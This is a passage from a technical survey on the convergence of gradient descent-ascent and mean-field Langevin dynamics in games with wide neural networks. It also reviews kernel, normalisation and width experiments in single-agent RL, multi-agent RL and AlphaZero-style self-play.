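The PL condition is also weaker than the property used in the fixed-kernel proof. In *PL conditions do not guarantee convergence of gradient descent-ascent dynamics*, Mourrat (2026) constructed a smooth payoff on a square that satisfies the two-sided condition and has one stationary point, yet simultaneous gradient flow from an open set of starting points circles the stationary point forever. Near the equilibrium the payoff is γx²/2 + xy − γy²/2 with γ ≈ 0.25, so players who start there spiral inwards. Further out, they follow closed curves. A variant that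 is strongly convex in one variable still has such cycles. The known convergence results under this condition require that the players start near the equilibrium or that one learns sufficiently faster than the other.

For general-sum games, *Global Convergence to Nash Equilibrium in Nonconvex General-Sum Games* (2026) uses an n-sided version of the condition. Such games can have several equilibria, and linear convergence requires additional conditions.

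### Bounding the path

In the algorithm of Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, the players take turns. The first player takes a gradient step, and the second player then responds to the new weights:

θ ← θ − η_θ∇_θL(θ,φ), then φ ← φ + η_φ∇_φL(θ,φ).

The step sizes are η_θ = μ_φ²/(18ℓ³) and η_φ = 1/ℓ, where ℓ bounds how fast the gradient changes with the weights. With ℓ = 1 and both PL constants equal to 0.1, the second player's step size is 1,800 times the first's, so the method separates the players' speeds as well as alternating their updates. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis stress the alternation, but Mourrat's example suggests that the difference in step size is at least as important. Very small alternating steps of equal size closely follow the simultaneous flow for any fixed length of time, and that flow can cycle.

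Yang, Kiyavash and He proved in 2020 that, under the two-sided condition, this algorithm reduces a potential P by the factor 1 − μ_θμ_φ²/(36ℓ³) in every round. P is a weighted sum of two gaps: the difference between the first player's worst-case loss and its equilibrium value, and the amount the second player could gain by a best response. For the constants above, a tenfold reduction takes about 83,000 rounds. If the smallest singular values of both networks were ten times smaller, it would take a million times as many rounds, because the factor depends on the sixth power of these values.

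A proof for neural networks must therefore keep the singular values away from zero throughout training. It has three steps:

1. At a random Gaussian start, the smallest singular value of each Jacobian is at least of order √m with high probability, where m is the width. The largest is at most of order √(nm) for n data points.
2. The Jacobian changes by at most β per unit of distance in weight space. Within the radius R = σ/(2β) of the start, its smallest singular value therefore stays above half its initial value σ, and the PL condition holds.
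3. While the condition holds, the length of each round's step is at most a constant times √P. Since P shrinks geometrically, the total length of the path is finite. If it is below R, the weights can never leave the region where the condition holds.

The last step avoids circularity in the same way as the early-stopping proof for TD. The last iterate converges to the Nash equilibrium at a linear rate, but the factor multiplying the error each round can be very close to 1. By the estimates in the first step, ℓ/μ_θ can be of order n, so the bound on the number of rounds can grow as n³. For n = 1,000 and all other constants equal to 1, the bound for a tenfold reduction in error is about 83 billion rounds.

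### Where the extra width comes from

The stated width is of order n³/d for inputs with d coordinates, ignoring logarithms and a factor of μ². With n = 1,000 and d = 32, this is about 31 million units. But the derivation gives n⁴/d³, which agrees with n³/d when n is close to d². For arbitrary inputs of length 1, the required width rises to n⁴, or 10¹² units for the same n. For ordinary minimisation, Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis give a width of order n in the main text, although their appendix cites n^(3/2) from earlier work.

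The difference comes from how the proof bounds the length of the path. In least-squares regression, gradient descent with small steps travels at most ‖e‖/σ, where e is the initial error. This distance is below σ/(2β) if σ² > 2β‖e‖. Since σ² is of order m, and β and ‖e‖ are both of order √(n/d), the width m only has to be of order n/d, which amounts to about n weights.

In a game, one player's loss can rise while the other player improves, so this calculation does not apply. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis bound the potential P by the size of the initial gradients and require those gradients to be smaller than about R². The gradient bound contains the largest singular value, of order √(nm), while R² is only of order md/n. The bound therefore grows as √m and R² as m, so the required width is the square of a ratio that itself grows as n²/d^(3/2). In effect, the proof requires training to start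 fairly close to equilibrium relative to R.

The printed proof also has a gap. The path bound contains a term for the faster player's own steps, of size 20ℓ²η_φ²/μ_φ, which the next simplification drops. To make other terms small, the proof then reduces the slower player's step size but keeps the original rate of convergence, even though convergence slows in proportion. By a rough count, correcting both points gives a width of order n⁴/d. The qualitative result should still hold, because the path length shrinks as 1/√m while the radius R grows as √m. The same scaling means that the weights of very wide networks hardly change, so the theorem covers finite networks but still relies on nearly constant Jacobians.

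The assumptions on the game and the networks are restrictive. Each player's individual loss must be strongly convex in its output, and the two players may interact only through a known bilinear term. This excludes matching pennies without a penalty. The activation function must be smooth, which excludes ReLU, and must not be odd, which excludes tanh. A further condition limits how the activation's output may change when its input shrinks. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis suggest GELU as a substitute for ReLU, but GELU fails this condition because its output is almost zero at −5 and −0.17 at −0.75. The function √(1+a²) − 1 meets all the conditions on the activation.

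Their experiment concerns a related theorem in which the networks stay fixed at random weights and the players choose the inputs. In a penalised game of rock-paper-scissors with five-dimensional inputs, both players reached the uniform strategy within 100,000 rounds. The experiment does not test how wide the networks must be to train their weights.

### Data from the players' own policies

The theorem covers a setting without states or transitions. In a Markov game, the players' policies determine which states appear in the data, so several parts of the proof would have to change.

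| Part of the proof | With fixed data | With data from the players' policies |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The same n points throughout | The states visited, which depend on both policies |
| Weight of each input in the loss | Constant | The share of time spent in the state, possibly close to zero |
| Bilinear coupling | A known, constant matrix | The Q-values at each state, which depend on both players' later choices |
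| Gradient | Exact | An estimate from samples |

If a player's penalty in state s is weighted by the time spent there, the PL constant μ becomes μν(s), and the smallest such value replaces μ in the bound. In the 20-move chain, the uniform policy reaches the goal about one time in a million. If both PL constants fell by that factor, the guaranteed progress per round would fall by a factor of 10¹⁸.

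The change in the coupling is more fundamental. A single agent's expected reward is not concave in its policy, but it is linear in its occupancy measure, the discounted share of time it spends on each state-action pair. With two players, this measure generally depends on both policies, so it cannot serve as the output of one player's network. An exception is a game in which one player controls all transitions. The controller's occupancy measure then depends only on its own policy, and the payoff is bilinear in that measure and the other player's policy. Even there, a proof would still need the map from the controller's weights to its occupancy measure to be well-conditioned, which fails if the controller rarely visits some states.

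Sampling also causes a problem, because the players still randomise at a mixed equilibrium and so the noise in their gradient estimates does not disappear. With constant step sizes and batch sizes, the path of the weights keeps getting longer, and a proof would have to bound their net movement instead of the path's length. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis list Markov games with overparameterised critics among their open problems.

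### Training distributions instead of weights

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues proposed another approach in 2020, in which each player trains a probability distribution over its choices. A choice can be a continuous action or all the weights of a network. Simulations represent each distribution with a set of particles. Each particle is a complete strategy, not a hidden unit as in the single-agent mean-field limit.

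If the first player draws x from μ and the second draws y from ν, the average payoff ∬ f(x,y) μ(dx) ν(dy) is linear in each distribution, however irregular f is. Every such game is thus hidden bilinear. (From here on, μ is a distribution and not a curvature.) Domingo-Enrich and colleagues add an entropy term for each player:

𝓕(μ,ν) = ∬ f dμ dν + ε∫ log μ dμ − ε∫ log ν dν.

The first player minimises 𝓕 and the second maximises it. During training, each particle follows the gradient of its average payoff against the other player's cloud, with added Gaussian noise of variance 2ε per unit of time.

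The entropy term makes the equilibrium unique. Against a fixed opponent, the first player's best response has a density proportional to exp(−V(x)/ε), where V is its average loss. The noise allows particles to cross barriers as they move toward this distribution. Under mild assumptions, a player converges exponentially to its best response if the opponent stays fixed. This follows from a log-Sobolev inequality, which Mourrat points out is the counterpart, for distributions, of the PL condition.

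Weak regularisation can make convergence extremely slow. In *Symmetric Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics for Distributional Minimax Problems*, Kim, Yamamoto and colleagues (2023) show that the convergence rate is at least εr·exp(−4C/ε), where ε is the regularisation strength, C is the maximum size of the payoffs, and r is the strength with which a prior pulls the particles back. For C = r = 1, the time needed to reduce the error tenfold is at most about 126 at ε = 1 and 5 × 10¹⁸ at ε = 0.1. Strong regularisation avoids this slowdown but moves the equilibrium further from that of the original game.

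### Separate speeds, averages and best responses

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues proved that if both players train at the same speed and the process converges, its limit is the regularised equilibrium, but they did not prove that it converges. Ma and Ying (2022) proved convergence when one player always responds optimally and instantly. Lu (2023) proved it when one player trains at a finite speed sufficiently greater than the other's. *Convergence of two-timescale gradient descent ascent dynamics* (2025) studies players training at separated speeds, both in games over distributions and in finite-dimensional games.

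Kim and colleagues treat the players symmetrically in two algorithms. In the first, each particle follows an average of the gradients from the whole history of play. This average changes more slowly as the history grows, so each player has time to approach its best response to the average. The Nash gap of the players' time-averaged distributions falls as 1/t when recent play receives more weight. This rate does not apply to the current distributions.

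In the inner loop of the second algorithm, noisy gradient steps approximate each player's best response while the opponent is held fixed. In the outer loop, each player mixes a fraction β of this response into its current distribution. After k rounds of the outer loop, the Nash gap is at most of order exp(−βk) + β, plus the error in the best responses. This bound holds for the last iterate, but β has to be small for an accurate result.

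For the averaged method, the errors from using a finite step size η and a finite number N of particles stay of order √η and 1/√N throughout training. Reaching a squared distance of δ from equilibrium takes on the order of δ^(−1/a) steps, where a is the log-Sobolev constant. This number can be large, about 10¹⁰ when δ and a are both 0.1.

Kim and colleagues tested both algorithms against plain descent-ascent in a one-dimensional game with 1,000 particles and ε = 0.01. Plain descent-ascent settled fastest, but to different distributions from the other two. The averaged method eventually did best when the researchers compared the three outputs against one another. Descent-ascent would have reached the same equilibrium if it had fully converged, so probably either the plain run had not converged or the finite steps and particles had changed its result. The comparison does not measure the true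 Nash gap, since better responses may exist outside the three outputs.

*Convergence of Time-Averaged Mean Field Gradient Descent Dynamics* (Lu and Monmarché, 2025) also uses averaged gradients, in zero-sum games with more than two players.

Other results keep the plain dynamics but restrict the game. *On the Convergence of Min-Max Langevin Dynamics and Algorithm* (Cai, Mitra and colleagues, 2024) assumes a payoff that is strongly convex in one player's choice and strongly concave in the other's. Two copies of the process driven by the same noise then approach each other, because the noise cancels in their difference and the curvature pulls them together. *Game on Random Environment, Mean-Field Langevin System and Neural Networks* (Conforti, Kazeykina and Ren, 2020) proves exponential convergence for any number of players if each player's gradient depends only weakly on the distributions.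 This assumption resembles the strong-noise condition for single-agent policy gradient, which also required the regularisation to outweigh the interaction.

Kim and colleagues apply their algorithms to zero-sum Markov games with finitely many states and continuous actions. In each round, the players solve a regularised game at every state with the Q-function frozen, then use the resulting values to update it. This is Shapley's operator with an entropy term. After k rounds, the error in the values is at most γ^k times the initial error, plus (e₁ + e₂)/(1−γ), where e₁ is the error in solving the games and e₂ is the largest error in the Q-update. If both are 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the second term is 0.2.

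The gradient learners therefore play only single-state games, and the contraction of Shapley's operator links the states. The analysis assumes the game is known. It gives each state its own pair of distributions, so nothing a player learns in one state carries over to another. A deep network may represent the Q-function, but its error must be small for every state and action.

### The single-timescale question

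In 2024, Wang and Chizat posed as an open problem whether plain descent-ascent at equal speeds always brings the two distributions to the regularised equilibrium, whether it does so at least from nearby starting points, and how fast. The first two questions now have answers.

Global convergence fails, as Mourrat and Pillaud-Vivien (2026), in *Oscillating solutions to the mean-field Langevin descent-ascent flow*, proved with the payoff

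f(x,y) = αxy − x²/2 + x⁴/12 + y²/2 − y⁴/12.

Without the first term, each player would prefer choices near √3 or −√3. The coupling αxy makes the players chase each other. If every particle of a player sits at the same point and there is no noise, the two positions m and n satisfy

dm/dt = −αn + m − m³/3, dn/dt = αm + n − n³/3.

For large α, every start except the origin leads to a cycle close to a circle of radius 2, with a period of about 2π/α. The noise spreads each cloud, but the motion around the cycle compresses it again. To first order, the variance v of the first player's cloud obeys

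dv/dt = 2(1 − m²)v + 2ε.

Over a cycle, m² averages about 2, so v settles near ε. At ε = 0.01, the cloud has a width of about 0.1 and moves around a circle of radius 2. Mourrat and Pillaud-Vivien prove that for large enough α and small enough ε, the clouds stay close to the cycle forever. At the equilibrium, each player's distribution has two equal peaks, near √3 and −√3, but the moving clouds never split in this way.

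The example has one state, infinitely many particles and exact gradients, so neither sampling error nor limited width causes the cycle. Convexity in the distribution together with entropy therefore does not guarantee global convergence in a game, although it does in supervised learning.

Seo, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Local exponential stability of mean-field Langevin descent-ascent and associated particle system*, prove local convergence for any twice continuously differentiable payoff on a torus, a bounded space without edges. If the initial distributions are close enough to equilibrium in Wasserstein distance, they converge to it exponentially fast. Near the equilibrium, the players' effects on each other cancel in the sum of their squared distances from it, as in matching pennies, and the entropy adds a restoring force in every direction. Wang and Chizat independently proved a similar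 result in 2026, with a more explicit but more demanding condition on the starting point. Seo and colleagues also show that the counterexample carries over to the torus, so it does not depend on the space being unbounded.

With N particles per player, the exponential rate does not depend on N, apart from an error that shrinks as a power of N. This guarantee lasts for a time exponential in N. After that, random fluctuations eventually carry the particles out of any neighbourhood of the equilibrium. If the game also has a stable cycle, it is unknown whether the particles spend a negligible share of their time near that cycle in the long run.

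## Experiments on width, feature movement and convergence

The linearised theorems imply that a wide enough network reaches its target and that its neural tangent kernel hardly changes during training. An experiment in which a wide network learns well supports only the first claim, because the network may have succeeded by changing its features. A network's failure to learn does not refute a theorem if the experiment broke the theorem's assumptions, for example by changing the policy during training or letting the weights move freely.

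*Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (2019) tested the second claim directly in supervised learning, by measuring the relative change in the kernel,

‖K_end − K_start‖ / ‖K_start‖,

for networks of several widths and output scales. The ratio is close to zero in a lazy network. When the features did move, a kernel method that used the final kernel generalised about as well as the trained network. A fixed kernel can thus describe the result of training even if the initial kernel does not. The main kernel studies in deep Q-learning measured other properties.

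### The kernel in deep Q-learning

Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019), in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, asked when a Q-learning step brings the predictions closer to the optimal values. For a fixed kernel and small enough steps, they prove that the largest error shrinks if every state-action pair i satisfies

(1+γ) Σ_{j≠i} |K_ij| ρ_j ≤ (1−γ) K_ii ρ_i,

where ρ_i is the share of pair i in the data. With uniform data and γ = 0.99, the off-diagonal entries in a row can add up to at most 0.5% of the diagonal entry. In the two-layer kernel of the earlier sections, a single other input at 60 degrees already contributes 33%. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Achiam and colleagues call it extremely restrictive.

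They measured the kernel at initialisation on 1,000 state-action pairs from each of three simulated robot tasks, using networks with one to four hidden layers of 32 to 256 units. The off-diagonal entries tended to grow relative to the diagonal as depth increased, but showed no clear relation to width. The width result is consistent with the theory, in which extra width makes the kernel more stable but not more diagonal.

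The kernel's diagonal entries tended to grow with width, as expected in ordinary implementations, which lack the theorems' 1/√m factor and so have a kernel roughly proportional to width. An experiment that changes only the width therefore also changes the effective step size. At the same learning rate, a gradient step could change the predictions of a 256-unit network about eight times as much as those of a 32-unit network.

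Achiam and colleagues then designed an algorithm, PreQN, that multiplies the TD errors in each batch by the inverse of the kernel. This largely cancels the effect of each update on the other inputs in the batch. In five robot tasks with seven runs each, PreQN performed about as well as TD3 and SAC, two standard actor-critic methods, although it used no target network. These runs used sine activations; with ReLU, PreQN occasionally diverged. In TD3, sine activations moved predictions more directly towards their targets, as the kernel measurements had suggested, but generally lowered the reward, perhaps because the researchers did not retune the other settings.

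Divergence is more common in offline learning, where the agent has a fixed dataset and cannot test its estimates by acting. Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, studied it with three-layer ReLU critics on D4RL, a standard set of offline tasks. Let X be the state-action pairs in the data, and X* the next states paired with the actions that the critic rates highest. If X* and the kernel stay fixed, a small step of size η changes the vector u of TD errors by ηAu, where

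A = γK(X*,X) − K(X,X).

The errors grow if A has an eigenvalue with a positive real part. With a single transition, this happens when an update raises the target more than it raises the prediction, as in the earlier example with values w and 2w.

In the experiments, runs with larger γ had positive eigenvalues and diverged. Within a run, the eigenvalue rose sharply as the value estimates began to explode. For a two-layer network trained with plain gradient steps, the theory also predicts that the inverse of the value estimate falls linearly. Yue and colleagues fitted a line to this inverse over steps 450 to 500. The line reached zero at step 605, the same step at which training collapsed.

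This agreement does not show that the networks were lazy, because Yue and colleagues found that the weights kept growing while the kernel's direction, meaning the relative sizes of its entries, settled. Doubling every weight of a three-layer ReLU network without biases multiplies its predictions by 8 and its kernel by 16, but leaves the kernel's direction unchanged. With the Adam optimiser, the weights grew in proportion to time and the predictions in proportion to time cubed, as the theory predicts. The kernel analysis therefore worked for networks whose weights had moved far from their initial values, where the linearised convergence theorems do not apply. Yue and colleagues do not know why the kernel's direction settles, and they exclude online learning because new data disturb that direction.

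Later studies also used the kernel without testing how its movement depends on width. *Balancing Expressivity and Robustness* (2025) computed it every 10,000 environment steps on 256 observations and actions, but it compared activation functions rather than widths and plotted only one seed. The DoorKey experiments in *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* used the infinite-width formula instead of a network, so they do not show whether an ordinary network's kernel stays fixed. Even with the formula, the researchers restarted the step-size schedule whenever new data arrived, to prevent collapse.

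Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties*, tested a consequence of the infinite-width theory. They trained a network by TD on artificial rewards whose true value function is another, randomly initialised network. They prove that, in the infinite-width limit, the trained network's remaining error equals the variance among many independently trained value networks. In offline grid-world experiments where the agent had to reject tasks it could not perform, this single network did as well as large ensembles. This suggests that the prediction is useful at finite width, although task scores do not measure the variance itself.

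### Normalisation and target networks

Most convergence proofs control training through width, small steps and a projection. Practical systems often use layer normalisation instead, which rescales each layer's activations separately for each input. Yue and colleagues computed the kernel of a two-layer ReLU network with two inputs and 10,000 hidden units. Without normalisation, an update at the point (0.1, 0.2) changed the prediction at (4, 4) about 4.5 times as much as the prediction at the updated point. With layer normalisation, the effect was largest at the updated point and faded with distance.

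A width of 10,000 therefore did not prevent harmful extrapolation. Cai and colleagues' theorem avoids this problem by assuming that all inputs have length 1.

Yue and colleagues also compared several techniques on one D4RL walking task, using TD3 without a slowly updated target network.

| Technique | Largest eigenvalue of A | Value estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Low | Stable |
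| Weight normalisation | Clearly reduced | Milder divergence |
| Batch normalisation | Low at first, then rising | Large oscillations |
| Weight decay or dropout | Similar to no regularisation | Similar to no regularisation |
| Imitation of the dataset's actions | Low | Biased towards the dataset's policy |

Layer normalisation also improved the policies. In six maze-navigation datasets with ten seeds each, it raised the average score of an existing method, Diffusion-QL, from 29.6 to 80.8. These scores are averages over the last ten checkpoints. At each run's best checkpoint, the original method averaged 75.4 and the normalised one 87.4, so most of the original method's shortfall came from losing good policies it had already found. Many policy optimisation theorems do not rule out this failure, because they guarantee only the quality of the best policy in the run.

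When CQL, another offline method, was trained on 1% of the transitions from nine robot datasets, normalisation raised its total score from 50 to 300, but it made little difference with all the data. In online learning on two robot tasks, SAC scored close to zero without its slowly updated target network, but performed as well as the standard version when layer normalisation replaced that network. The results of comparing network sizes can therefore depend on which of these devices the researchers include.

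### Features that stop adapting

A lazy network uses the same kernel for every new target. If the features move, the network starts learning each new target from weights trained on earlier ones. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) argues that this breaks a condition of many convergence proofs. The kernel of an overparameterised network has full rank with probability one when the initial weights are random, but this is not guaranteed for trained weights.

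The kernel can lose rank through dormant units, whose output is close to zero on all the data. A completely inactive ReLU unit has no gradient and contributes nothing to the kernel, so a layer of 1,000 units with 600 inactive has an effective width of 400. Sokar and colleagues showed in 2023 that changing targets can produce dormant units. Yue and colleagues connect exploding values with a collapse in the rank of the learned features, as earlier work had done.

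More parameters do not always make this problem worse. *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning Enables Parameter Scaling* (2025) trained agents of different sizes on the MT10 and MT50 benchmarks (10 and 50 robot tasks). Large models had far fewer dormant units when they learned many tasks. The effect of size therefore depended on the variety of the data, and the convergence theorems do not include that variety as a separate quantity.

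### Larger networks for a single agent

According to the theorems, the error due to finite width shrinks as the network widens, but in Atari games, larger networks often perform worse. *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested DQN, the original deep Q-learning algorithm, and Rainbow, which adds several improvements to it. Both performed worse as their networks became wider and deeper. Greater depth also reduced the gradients almost to zero.

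*Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) ran Rainbow on 20 Atari games at one, two, four and eight times the usual width. Widening only the bottleneck, where the image encoder feeds into the later layers, reduced performance about as much as widening the entire network. This suggests that the decline comes from the bottleneck rather than the total number of units. These results do not contradict the theorems, since the agents' policies and data kept changing.

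Several modifications make larger networks useful. *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists residual connections, mixtures of smaller expert networks, a classification loss for values, and the gradual removal of weights. A survey, *Scaling DRL for Decision Making* (2025), adds spectral normalisation, which limits how sharply the critic's output can change. When researchers introduce such a modification together with a larger network, the improvement may come from the modification rather than the size.

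*Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (2025) varies the width of regularised residual critics from 256 to 4,096 units and otherwise keeps the architecture fixed. In earlier tests of these architectures, extra width had helped more than extra depth. The main experiments cover 13 simulated control tasks, with batches of 4 to 4,096 samples and one to eight updates per environment step. Because all the critics are regularised, this design can isolate the effect of width but not show whether width would help without regularisation.

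Depth helped more than width in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (2025), where agents learned to reach goals. Wider four-layer networks consistently did better in three environments, but eight layers of 256 units outperformed the widest of them, including one with 2,048 units per layer in a humanoid task. The wider network had roughly 30 times as many weights, because the number of weights grows with the square of the width but only linearly with depth. The paper states this relation the wrong way round. The agents learned to recognise which future states belong to the same trajectory, a contrastive objective that does not use a TD target, so the result is weak evidence about how width affects the convergence of TD.

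### Width in cooperative benchmarks

QMIX, a common method in cooperative learning, uses a mixing network to combine the agents' separate Q-values into a team value that can never fall when one agent's Q-value rises. In *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Harding and colleagues (2021) increased the width of QMIX's hidden layers from 64 to 256 on a very difficult StarCraft map, and the win rate across five runs rose by 18%. Widening the agents' own networks helped more than widening the mixing network.

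Other settings had effects at least as large as that of width. A longer exploration phase raised the win rate by 23% on the same map, and replacing the RMSProp optimiser with Adam raised it by 100% on another. With all settings tuned and 256 units, QMIX won 93% of games on the first map, compared with 3% for the original version, so width explains only part of the improvement.

Hu and colleagues also describe a game in which two agents receive 12 if both choose their first action, −12 if only one does, and 0 otherwise. QMIX may rank the actions wrongly in this game, because its team value cannot represent these payoffs. Widening the networks does not help, because the restriction applies at every size.

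*Fully Independent Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Pina, Artaud and De Silva, 2024) varied the width of independent Q-learners. On a StarCraft map with three agents, networks with 32 units learned poorly, while those with 64 or 128 learned much faster. In a second task, four predators hunted two prey on a 7 × 7 grid. The team received a reward of 20 for a capture and lost 3 whenever a predator attempted one alone. The agents failed at every width without communication, but they learned the task when they could exchange messages, and wider networks then helped considerably.

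The predator task resembles the coordination game in the earlier section. If we ignore later rewards and the small penalty for each step, an attempt has a positive expected reward only if another predator joins in more than 13% of the time. If the predators rarely coordinate at first, each learns not to try. But the experiment does not prove that this caused the failure, because messages also gave the agents information about parts of the grid they could not see.

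*A Recipe for Stable Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Lee and Zhang, 2026) compares ways of combining critics on expert data from a robot that several agents control together. Separate critics and a simple sum of critics remained stable, but with a nonlinear mixing network the estimates grew exponentially across random seeds. However, in a two-step game with five seeds, the sum led the agents to a safe reward of 7, while the mixing network led them to the best reward of 8.

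Lee and colleagues attribute the explosion to the mixing network's Jacobian, the derivatives of the team value with respect to the individual values. In their analysis, training can diverge when γ times the norm of this Jacobian exceeds 1. This explanation is incomplete, because the sum of two critics has a Jacobian of norm √2 and so meets the criterion for γ above 0.71, yet it remained stable. As a remedy, they normalise the scale of the values when training both the actor and the critic. They did not vary the width in this comparison, so it does not show whether a wider mixing network would be more stable.

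### Self-play

The clearest benefit of width in a game comes from AlphaZero, which learns board games by playing against itself using tree search. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained it on Connect Four and Pentago with hidden layers of 4 to 256 units. They used six random seeds per setting and trained each agent for 10,000 optimisation steps. Playing strength grew as the number of parameters to the power 0.88 in Connect Four and 0.87 in Pentago. In Connect Four, an agent with twice as many parameters as its opponent should therefore score about 65% against it. The largest agents came within 10 points of a perfect player on the Elo scale, which predicts the score between two players from their ratings.

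These results do not test the theorems about two networks that train against each other, because one AlphaZero network plays both sides. The players also take turns and see the whole board, so optimal play needs no randomisation and the rotation in matching pennies need not occur. AlphaZero trains its value estimates on the final results of games, which avoids the moving target of TD. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), an earlier study of Hex, found that strength grew with computation, but it increased width and depth together.

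In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) trained AlphaZero agents on Checkers and Oware, a game of capturing seeds, using networks with three hidden layers. Playing strength rose with network width up to a point and then fell. The agents had not reached perfect play, since Oware agents with different training settings achieved higher ratings.

The larger Oware networks predicted the results of late positions better and those of early positions worse, although early moves matter more. In the largest network, the error on early positions fell and then rose towards the end of training. Neumann and Gros suggest that the correct values of early positions keep changing as the players improve, while those of late positions are almost fixed. The network may then forget the early positions as it fits the late ones. Most value-learning theorems assume a fixed policy, which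 rules out this mechanism.

Elo ratings can also hide cycles. If one agent always plays rock, another paper and a third scissors, all three have the same rating, although each always loses to one of the others. Rising ratings during self-play therefore do not show that the Nash gap is shrinking.

DeepMind designed the training of AlphaStar, its 2019 program for the video game StarCraft II, to prevent such cycles. It kept frozen copies of past agents in a league. The main agents played against themselves and these copies, with more games against opponents that often beat them. Other agents, called exploiters, trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the whole league. AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level, above 99.8% of ranked human players. In comparisons of training methods, plain self-play also produced high ratings, but its agents were more likely to lose to some of their past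 versions.

DeepMind's later program for the board game Stratego, DeepNash (2022), used no league. Its training penalised deviations from a reference policy through the rewards, continued until the policy settled, then made that policy the new reference and repeated the process. The penalty stabilises play in the same way as the regularisation in the previous section, and updating the reference is meant to remove the bias the penalty causes. DeepNash won 84% of its online games against expert human players. This win rate does not measure the Nash gap, because Stratego is too large for anyone to compute an exact best response.
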